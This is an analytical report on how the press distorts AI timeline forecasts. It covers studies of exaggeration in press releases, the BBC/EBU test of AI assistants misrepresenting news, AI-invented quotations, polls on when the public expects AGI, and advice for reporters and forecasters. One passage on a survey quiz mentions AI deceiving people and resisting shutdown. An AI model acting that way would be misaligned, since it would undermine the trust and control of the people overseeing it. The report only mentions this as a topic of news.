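Some errors are already in the source, so a journalist can repeat them while quoting it correctly. Wiblin criticises headlines claiming that 95% of companies' AI projects fail, a figure based on a misreading of a graph in the report itself. Only about 20 in every 100 companies had tried a custom AI tool, and about five of those, or a quarter, succeeded. The other 80 or so had never run a pilot but were counted as failures.

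Press releases are the best-studied stage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, the original papers, and 668 news stories. They graded the strength of claims on a seven-point scale. Saying that drinking wine "might increase" cancer risk, for example, ranks above "is associated with" and below "increases". Of the releases about studies that had found only a correlation, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper.

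News stories mostly followed the press release. They exaggerated the causal claim 81% of the time when the release did, but only 18% of the time when it didn't. Applied to the 261 stories in this part of the study, those rates give about 75 exaggerated stories that followed an exaggerated release and 30 that followed an accurate one. Universities had therefore already made the mistake in roughly seven out of ten exaggerated stories, and newsrooms introduced it in the rest.

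This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because an exciting finding might tempt a press officer and a journalist independently. But the pattern held up when Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. They got almost the same result for causal claims, 82% against 16%, and also mention a trial in which a similar pattern appeared.

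Their results for health advice were different. In 2011, stories were much more likely to exaggerate advice if the press release had done so, but in the later sample the link disappeared. One reason may be that the coding rules counted any new advice as exaggeration. A journalist who reported that chocolate might protect the heart and sensibly advised readers not to eat too much would have counted as exaggerating.

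Neither British study found clear evidence that exaggerated press releases get more coverage, though press officers may exaggerate because they expect them to. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A Dutch study did find that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

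Universities can also improve their press releases, as Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. This is encouraging for AI forecasts because a research group that publishes a survey also writes its own summary, which it can correct more easily than a hundred articles. Better press releases would help less with company leaders' forecasts, many of which come from interviews.

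### Errors in the newsroom

Journalists seldom ask an outside expert to comment, though doing so is a standard safeguard. In *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019) combined the 2011 British stories with 185 Dutch ones from 2015. Only 7.5% of the British stories and 7.0% of the Dutch ones contained a new quotation from an outside expert, while 64% of the British stories copied a quotation from the press release.

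| Story | Exaggerated the cause | Did not | Share exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an outside expert | 6 | 40 | 13.0% |
| Without one | 172 | 440 | 28.1% |

The odds of exaggeration were 172 to 440 in stories without an outside expert and 6 to 40 in stories with one, so they were 2.6 times higher without an expert. Odds aren't the same as risk, and the share of exaggerated stories was only about 2.2 times higher. Because only 46 stories had an outside expert, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.3. If three more of those 46 stories had exaggerated, the ratio would have been 1.6.

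It is also unclear whether the outside expert made the difference, because a journalist with the time and inclination to call one probably also reads the paper more carefully. New quotations in general, most of which came from the study's own authors, made no difference. Exaggeration appeared in 28% of stories that had one and 26% of those that didn't. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that for an AI forecast, calling the forecaster again may be less useful than calling someone who disagrees. The forecaster is still the best person to ask what a forecast meant.

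Headline errors should be counted separately because editors often write the headlines, but these studies don't do that. Sumner and colleagues graded the title together with the first two sentences. Bratton and colleagues graded only the opening sentences of news stories, and mention a German study that found exaggerated headlines at similar rates. In the coverage of forecasts, some of the worst errors were in headlines above fairly accurate articles, such as the one that dropped "I think" from Huang's claim about AGI. An audit limited to the body of each article would miss these errors.

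Rewriting by other outlets may add further errors, though researchers have measured this less directly. Wright and colleagues found that general news outlets departed further from the papers than press releases or specialist science and technology outlets did. Some of that difference is just plainer language for a wider audience. But the risk of distortion grows with each retelling. If each one has a 10% chance of introducing a distortion and nobody corrects it, a story has only a 66% chance of going through four retellings with no new distortions. Corrections don't always stop an error from spreading, either. In coverage of *AI 2027*, the 2034 date was still circulating in October.

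### Asking the people quoted

Another way to measure accuracy is to send a published story to the people quoted in it and ask them to mark the mistakes. They know what they meant, so they can spot errors that outsiders would miss. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, and all had concerns about at least one report of their work. A researcher with 20 good stories and one bad one would be included in that count, so the result doesn't mean most reports were wrong.

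The people quoted may also mistake an unwelcome story for an inaccurate one. For example, the AI Futures Project's complaint about the Guardian in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* was partly unfair. The group chose the articles it listed because it objected to them, so the list can't show what share of the coverage was wrong. To measure that share, a survey would have to ask forecasters to assess a random sample of articles and have someone independent check their answers.

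Checking with sources before publication might prevent some errors. According to Bossema and colleagues, Dutch journalists usually let interviewees read an article to correct factual errors, while British journalists consider this bad practice. The objection is reasonable, since a company chief who sees a draft may try to soften it. Journalists could reduce that risk by reading only the forecast back to the speaker, with its date and conditions.

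### AI summaries and invented quotations

One in five Britons now use AI to access news, according to a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). This adds another retelling between the source and the reader.

The largest test of how AI assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

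Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, although the overall figure is often taken to mean that AI gets the news wrong almost half the time. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing sources and links that didn't support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of that, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants.

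Some of the errors resemble those in reports of forecasts. Gemini added words to a quotation from a French radio programme and presented the programme's satire as fact. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes another answer, in which Copilot cited a 2023 article correctly but said NATO had 30 members, which was out of date because Sweden had joined since then. An assistant could make the same mistake with an accurate article from January 2026, by presenting Kokotajlo's forecast from that month as his latest.

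The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they want regulators to act and fear losing readers to AI answers. They also didn't grade their own stories in the same way, so the test can't show whether AI summaries are less accurate than human ones. The tools were already improving, as the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with significant problems fell from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second.

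The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (October 2025) expressed hope of repeating the research regularly, but no later round seems to have appeared. The 45% figure therefore describes free tools from a year and a half ago, and current models are far more capable.

A different test from August 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). But rejecting a false premise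 is a different skill from summarising a forecast without losing its conditions.

AI tools can also introduce errors before publication. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article because it contained invented quotations. The European publisher Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, a former head of its Irish division, for using AI in his work without checking the results. One of the people he misquoted wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that he had published made-up quotations attributed to eight commentators, academics and journalists.

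Invented quotations are worse than selective ones because there is no original statement to restore. They can also be hard to spot, since a language model tends to produce something the expert might well have said, but a reader can catch them by searching the transcript for the words.

It is hard to tell how common AI-written quotations are. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports the results of running detection software on the quotations in 30,462 articles. The software flagged a quotation as AI-written in 24% of the articles it classified as AI-generated, compared with 3% of those it classified as human-written.

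Some of these quotations may be real, because the software is less reliable on short passages, and press officers and executives can use AI to write statements that they then issue. About 70% of the articles with a flagged quotation were not themselves flagged as AI-generated.

### A design for the missing audit

An audit of AI forecast coverage could borrow the best parts of these studies. The auditors would search a news database for every article in one year that mentions AGI, superintelligence or a similar milestone along with a date. They would keep the articles that attribute a forecast to a named person or group, then draw a random sample. They should include specialist sites, local papers and rewrites, and should not add famous mistakes that the draw missed.

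The auditors would then find the original statement for each article. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, separates this kind of work into two steps, first identifying texts that discuss the same information and then measuring how the information changed. The first step is easy to get wrong with forecasts, because people like Hassabis and Huang give several versions in a year. If nobody can find the original, the auditors should report that as a separate result rather than count the article as accurate or wrong.

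A coding sheet for the second step could look like this:

| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Right, wrong, or one person turned into a group |
| Milestone | Same, easier, harder or undefined |
| Date | Same, earlier or later, and whether the article names the statistic |
| Probability | Same, higher, lower or missing |
| Conditions | Kept, changed or dropped |
| Day of the forecast | Right, wrong or missing |
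| Quotations | Exact, altered, misleadingly cut, given to the wrong person or invented |
| Headline | The first six items again, for the headline alone |
| Stage | The earliest version that contains the error |

If the auditors recorded the direction of each change, they could count exaggeration and dismissal separately. They would also need a rule for deciding which changes matter, or they would repeat the problem with the chocolate advice. They could count only changes that would alter what a reader believes about the forecast. It would help if coders read the article and wrote down what they believed before opening the original, because someone who already knows the forecast's conditions may not notice that the article omits them.

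Two people should code every article separately, with a third to settle disagreements, as Bratton and colleagues did. Training seems to matter a great deal. Sumner and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.88 with detailed instructions, while Wührl and colleagues got 0.2 from people they recruited online. Vicsek and colleagues trained three graduate students and also reported high agreement. A trial on about 30 articles would show which items on the coding sheet need clearer rules.

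The number of articles to check depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the expected error rate and e is the margin of error. Health stories exaggerated causal claims in 39% of cases in the first British study and 49% in the second, so 40% is a reasonable starting guess for p. With a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.0025, or about 370 articles.

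About 370 articles is the minimum, because many articles repeat the same interview and tend to share errors. If the sample has five articles for each original statement, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the auditors would need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many articles, or more than 800. They could instead pick one article at random for each statement and stay near 370, but the result would describe the typical forecast more than the typical article. Comparing two kinds of outlet also takes a larger sample, with about 350 articles from each kind needed to detect a difference between error rates of 40% and 30%.

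The work would be slow but feasible. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours for each set of paper, release and stories, so 370 sets would take each coder 1,100 to 1,500 hours. Many forecasts are shorter than a scientific paper, but some sources are long, such as a three-hour podcast. AI could do some of the searching and a first round of coding. The language models that Wührl and colleagues tried did badly at this, but those were small models from 2023, and today's would probably do much better. The auditors could check this by comparing the AI's codes with the two human coders' codes.

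Once the auditors had the original statements, they could also ask several AI assistants to summarise them, and the auditors could code those summaries on the same sheet. They could then compare the errors AI makes with the errors journalists make on the same forecasts, which the broadcasters' test did not do.

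## What coverage does to public beliefs about AI timelines

Some press reports distort AI forecasts, but there is much less evidence about whether this gives readers false beliefs about when AI will arrive, or whether those beliefs then make them trust forecasters less or support different policies. Critics of AI coverage usually assume that all of this happens. They also disagree about which way coverage misleads people. The public should expect AGI too soon if Marcus is right that the press repeats company leaders' claims too readily, but too late if Hashim is right that most journalists scoff at AGI.

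### What the public expects

Polls taken in the same month can give very different impressions. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It reports that 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. (The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, calls the first figure a "majority".)

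Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results, including the text respondents read. That text defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project or diagnosing patients. Respondents also read the names of four companies working on it, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow "within months or even weeks". The order of the results suggests that people read this before giving their dates. If so, anyone without a settled view had good reason to choose an early date.

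Later that October, YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. According to Android Central, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". In the same poll, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. These add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents called both outcomes likely. Both could happen if AI matches human intelligence but never exceeds it. These results are much harder to reconcile with half the country expecting superhuman AI by 2030.

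Swedes seem far more doubtful. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that 1,026 people completed, about a quarter of those invited. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, yet 33.9% thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. A few people may have imagined a superintelligence that can't do some manual jobs, but many probably answered the questions without a single picture of the future in mind.

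The best comparison of public and expert beliefs comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks its expert panel, its superforecasters and a group from the American public the same questions. These are some of their answers from April and May 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
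| How long a task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| How big will AI's impact be by 2040, on a scale that ends at 10? (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? (share saying yes) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On these questions the public expected slower progress than the experts did, which fits Hashim's complaint better than Marcus's. The public was probably also further from the truth. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with an 80% time of three hours and six minutes, which already exceeded the public's median for the end of the year. If these times doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo had estimated in April, they would reach eight hours before the end of 2026, years earlier than either the experts (2030) or the public (2037) expected.

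The institute recruited many of its public participants from earlier research and weighted their answers to match the population. People who enjoy forecasting surveys may follow AI more closely than other people do, so the typical American might answer differently.

AI researchers and the public sometimes make nearly the same forecast. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers and the American public when AI would have experiences of its own. On one measure, both groups put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 71%.

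### Why a gap doesn't show that the press caused it

A difference between two polls may come from the questions rather than from press coverage. Two similar questions in the AI Impacts survey produced dates 69 years apart. Estimates of risk can vary even more with how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a survey that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

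Many Americans already gave early dates before the current wave of coverage. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey from years before ChatGPT in which the public put a 54% chance on machines outperforming the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. When the Sentience Institute asked about AGI in 2023 without defining it, the median answer was two years. Recent headlines can't have created the earlier expectations, although older headlines and films may have.

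A busy year of AI news also did little to change the public's views. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the public raised its estimate of AI's impact by 0.07 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters and 0.20 for its experts. Most people may not have read the stories, or may have read them and been unmoved.

People also learn about AI from social media, science communicators, friends and their own use of chatbots. Beliefs can also influence coverage, since people who already fear AI are more likely to click on frightening stories, and editors notice what people click on. The link between knowledge and concern is also hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 79% of people with high scores on a quiz about AI's abilities called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48%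 of those with low scores. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having followed news about AI's dangers.

Reporters make the same leap from sequence to cause, although a single poll can't show where people got their fears. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of respondents to a poll saw a moderate risk, "in the wake of" warnings from the industry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), which apparently covered the same poll, described people as terrified and as "buying" what AI leaders told them.

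It is also unclear what would count as a mistaken belief, since someone can be wrong about what experts think of AI but right about AI itself, or the reverse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the experts who answered AI Impacts in 2022. Nine of the milestones on their list had happened by the time he wrote, all earlier than the experts' median forecast and some before the survey began. A reader who misremembered those experts as more bullish than they were would have had a more accurate view of AI. Misreporting is still a fault, but these polls can't measure the damage because they asked people only what they themselves expect, not what they think experts expect.

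### Experiments on headlines and ranges

Experiments can isolate the effect of a report by randomly assigning people to read different versions. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues did this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), giving participants accurate articles under headlines that stressed either the main point or a minor one. In one article, burglaries had risen very slightly over a year but fallen by much more over a decade, so a headline about the rise was true but misleading. The misleading headlines affected what people remembered and concluded, even though the articles contained the full facts.

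The burglary article closely resembles the coverage of Kokotajlo's dates, which had moved later since 2025 but were still decades earlier than in 2018. The effect could be larger outside the laboratory, where many people read only the headline, or smaller, because people there have other sources and more time.

*Combatting rumors around the French election* reports an experiment in which people read articles debunking political rumours. Whether the headline was a statement or a question made no difference to their beliefs or memory, but neither version was misleading. Readers could freely recall only about 16% of an article's content, so they are unlikely to recall a hedge in the ninth paragraph. They did much better on multiple-choice questions (67% correct, against 33% for guessing). Average belief in the rumours fell from above 4 to below 2 on a ten-point scale, so corrections can work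 on people who read them.

Reporters sometimes drop a forecaster's range for fear that uncertainty will put readers off. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the results of all four experiments and gives effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

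| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range reduced trust very little, and vague words reduced it more. When an article said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, "range between 17,000 and 215,000", trust in the number stayed about the same. But when it gave only the range, trust fell by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

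The team then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty, but it had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Older studies were more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

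Most of these experiments used statistics about the present or the past, but Kerr and colleagues also tested projections of future COVID-19 figures, and giving a range again had little effect on trust. AI forecasts have very wide ranges, though. Even assuming that AGI comes this century, the middle half of the expert panel's forecast spans 26 years, and some readers might reasonably conclude that nobody knows when it will come. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made little difference to how uncertain people thought a number was, but they didn't test anything nearly that wide.

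### Experiments on AI news

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related question in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. So headlines can change what people worry about, at least during a survey.

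Forecast dates seem to have less effect on the public. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told about 2,400 American adults that experts expected AI to transform society by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but barely changed their support for policies such as retraining workers. A reporter who shifts a forecast by several years may therefore change readers' policy views very little, although months of headlines could have more effect than the one short text participants read.

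Neither experiment compared an accurate report of a forecast with a distorted one. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving one group the AI Futures Project's January update and another a news story about a delay to 2034, then asking both groups what Kokotajlo expects, how much they trust him and what governments should do. They would need to ask again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

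### False alarms

When the press reports a probability as a deadline, the forecaster looks foolish if the date passes without the event. Suppose ten forecasters each correctly give a different disaster a 10% chance of happening next year. On average, one of the disasters will happen. If newspapers have reported all ten forecasts as firm predictions, the other nine forecasters will seem to have been wrong, and readers will have good reason to ignore similar warnings, including the next one that comes true. The forecasters can't prevent this by forecasting better, because their odds were already correct.

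Live Science's headline *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* gave the earliest year, while the article's summary said that scientists generally expect AGI before 2040. In February, Wong (2026) wrote in The Atlantic article *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* that 2026 was, according to some predictions, "the year that an all-powerful AI will arrive". The year is almost over, and a reader who remembers only those two lines will probably conclude that the experts were wrong again.

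Weather forecasters have studied false alarms for decades, with mixed results. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. But *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998), a study of coastal residents who had faced two hurricane evacuation orders in 1996, found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

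The experiment most relevant to misreported forecasts is Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They trusted advice somewhat less when it had often been wrong. They made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing. This suggests that printing the odds protects trust in a forecaster better than issuing fewer warnings. However, the participants got quick feedback on many forecasts, whereas AGI can arrive only once.

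Polls show no sign so far that missed dates have made Americans complacent about AI. The public's own median forecast in 2023 implied AGI in 2025, and that year has passed. Yet in September 2026, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Rapid progress may have made up for any credibility lost through missed dates, which might have done much more damage if AI had stalled.

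Reports that a forecast has moved later can falsely reassure readers. Someone who read in January 2026 that the danger had moved from 2027 to 2034 might have stopped worrying, although 2034 wasn't Kokotajlo's own date and his forecasts soon moved earlier again. False reassurance could be worse than false alarm, because people who prepare too late can't get the years back. But preparing too early can also do harm, since people may abandon careers or governments may pass hasty laws. Nobody seems to have measured whether the January stories reassured anyone. If they did, the effect was brief or limited, because in March a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

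### What officials do with forecasts

Documented cases of officials relying on a press version of a forecast are hard to find. The best-known reader of *AI 2027*, US Vice President JD Vance, read the scenario itself, according to Axios' *First look*, so he could see the authors' warning that it was one of many possible futures. Axios describes it as a report "predicting dire outcomes", which leaves out the more hopeful of its two endings. An official who knew only that description would understand the scenario less well than Vance did. There is little evidence of what Vance did with what he read.

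The clearest case of an official losing trust in forecasters over a false alarm is probably Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who reportedly felt misled about *AI 2027*. But the press was hardly to blame, because he reacted before the newspaper stories about a delay to 2034 appeared.

Even if coverage changes public opinion, policy may not follow. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump has nevertheless resisted slowing AI down, citing competition with China, a reason that doesn't depend on any particular date for AGI.

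## How to report or give a forecast accurately

Many errors in reports of AI forecasts begin in the interview, when a reporter writes down a year without asking what is supposed to happen by then. Reporters can prevent these errors by asking a few questions.

| Subject | What to ask | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | "What would AI have to do for you to say it had happened?" | Printing "AGI" with no definition |
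| Date and probability | "By what year is it as likely as not? What chance do you give it by the end of 2027?" | Confusing the mode with the median |
| Conditions | "Are you assuming that nobody slows AI down?" | Losing an "if" |
| Last forecast | "What did you say a year ago about this same milestone?" | Reporting a delay that never happened |
| Future evidence | "What result would change your mind?" | Leaving readers baffled by the next revision |

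Reporters can help readers make sense of later news by asking forecasters what would change their minds. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By their estimate, the METR report that changed their forecasts implied a factor of 1.7. A reader who had seen the 4% in August would have understood why the forecast dates then moved so quickly.

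Reporters can also distort an answer by asking only for the extreme case. One researcher told Smith and colleagues about a journalist who wanted to know the worst things that can happen if you don't read a website's terms of service. The researcher explained that the worst cases never happen, but listed some. The article was about "5 Horrible Things" and left out the hedging. A reporter who asks an AI forecaster for the worst case should also ask how likely it is.

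Recording the conversation can help prevent long disputes over what was said. The arguments over what Minsky and Masson said lasted for years, partly because nobody had a complete tape.

The climate experiments described earlier support printing the number beside the word. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's January correction suggested that the group use a standard set of probability words, like Sherman Kent's. This might make the group's posts more consistent, but newspaper readers wouldn't know what probability each word stood for. Some experts would rather not give a percentage, for decent reasons. A number thought up during an interview can look like the result of a calculation, and a headline can easily repeat it without the definition or the conditions. If an expert refuses to give a number, the reporter should quote the expert's own word and not convert it into one.

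### Should sources see the story first?

Dutch journalists often let interviewees check an article before publication. The argument for this is that experts know what they meant. Kokotajlo would have seen at once that 2034 wasn't his date, and Emily Bender would have objected to the word "concede".

Sources who review a passage before publication may withdraw a candid remark, and a large company could hold up the story for days. Readers might also wonder who had the final say. These objections are much stronger when the source is the head of an AI company than when it is an academic who runs a survey.

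Smith and colleagues let their interviewees check the passages that quoted them. Nobody withdrew a quotation, though several people asked for changes to hide identifying details. This is mildly encouraging, but the quotations were anonymous and the interviewees risked little.

A reporter can avoid most of these problems by reading back only the forecast: "You think there's a 50% chance that AI will match top experts by 2030, if nobody slows it down. Is that right?" This takes a few seconds and reveals nothing about the rest of the article. The expert can correct the facts but can't veto what is published. It is better to check direct quotations against the recording than with the speaker, who may wish they had put it differently.

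### Before and after publication

A report of a forecast should link to the original statement, preferably to a dated version, because forecasters update their websites. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists both the AI Futures Project's December model and the Guardian's story about the delay among its sources, so listeners can compare the two.

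A reporter can give a forecaster's record and interests in one sentence: "Amodei, whose company sells AI coding tools, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and it didn't." That sentence is accurate but a little unfair, since his 12-month forecast came much closer. Todd summarizes company leaders' forecasts in general more fairly, saying that readers who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well over the past 18 months. Reporters should give critics' records and interests in the same way.

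A reporter can suggest two accurate headlines to the editor along with the article. Someone who hasn't read the article should then read the headline and write down who expects what, when, and how confidently. If those answers don't match the article, the headline needs to change. The Independent's headline "could be last technology humanity ever builds" would fail this test because it omits the "if" in Fazl Barez's sentence.

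A correction should state what was wrong, including any error in the headline, and when the outlet fixed it. If the article was accurate but the expert has since changed the forecast, a dated update is fairer to the reporter than a correction. Either should be published quickly, because other outlets may copy the story. One of the researchers in Smith and colleagues' study had seen 20 or 30 near-copies follow a single news agency story. Sometimes the first story described something as a possibility, and the later ones presented it as fact for a whole day.

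### What the expert can do

An expert can make accurate reporting easier by publishing one dated statement of the forecast and saying which number to quote. For example, the invented expert from the first section could write: "As of 5 December 2026, I give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by late 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2040 or never. I haven't changed these numbers since June." The statement should then define AGI. If the expert instead tells an interviewer that "2027 is the most likely year", 2027 will probably appear in the headline.

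Reporters are least likely to drop a hedge or condition when it is inside the sentence they want to quote. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues put the assumption about a slowdown in brackets at the end, where anyone can cut it without readers noticing. They could have written, "Unless someone deliberately slows AI down, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027." A reporter could still remove the first clause, but would have to do so deliberately.

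When a forecast changes, the expert should give the old date, the new one and the reason. Kokotajlo and colleagues did this well in April by reporting that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved "from late 2029 to mid 2028" and listing the evidence behind the change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* opens with the statement that the group's timelines "haven't changed much (they got slightly shorter)", which is hard to misreport as a delay. The title of Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) also makes the direction clear. In it, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative a few weeks later.

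Requests for corrections work best when they are quick and specific. The AI Futures Project published its complaint on 27 January, 20 days after eWeek ran its version of the story. It is better to email each outlet on the first day, quote the faulty sentence and supply a replacement. The replacement should be no longer than the original, because editors care about space. *Wired* refused one researcher's request to fix a wrong affiliation because the right one was "too many words".

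### Scenarios and personal blogs

Experts disagree about whether to publish a vivid scenario set in a particular year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* that way because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". The concrete detail also made the scenario possible to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it further.

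The argument against putting a year in the title is that many people took it as the forecast. The grading relied on the dated predictions in the text, which would have been just as useful under a title with no year, so forecasters can keep the dates in the story and leave them off the cover, although they may lose some readers. If they want a year in the title, they should put the odds right beneath it.

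Some experts would rather avoid reporters and publish on their own blog or podcast. There they have room to state every condition on a forecast, and one researcher in Smith and colleagues' study started a blog to have "control" over how people presented the work. However, a researcher's online audience tends to be other researchers, and nobody on a personal blog asks awkward follow-up questions. Forecasters can also oversell their own work, as the November headline about the intelligence explosion shows.

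Refusing to talk doesn't keep reporters from publishing a story. One team spent so long debating whether to answer a newspaper they distrusted that it published before they agreed. "Basically, they made up a story about our paper," one of them said. It makes sense for most experts to publish the written forecast first and then give interviews that refer back to it. Those who speak badly without preparation can turn down live radio and television and still talk to print reporters.

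### What published guidance covers

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the best-known advice. Kapoor and Narayanan based it on more than 50 articles from five outlets, according to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. Several of the pitfalls apply to forecasts, including making unsupported claims about future progress, treating company spokespeople as neutral, and leaving limitations until the end of the article. The list doesn't cover how to report medians, conditions or revised dates.

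Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist is also aimed at hype, so a reporter could follow all 18 items and still dismiss a serious forecast unfairly. One of its examples of an unjustified claim is a 2021 sentence in *The New York Times* predicting that chatbots "will eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that the sentence had no evidence behind it, but the prediction has held up well.

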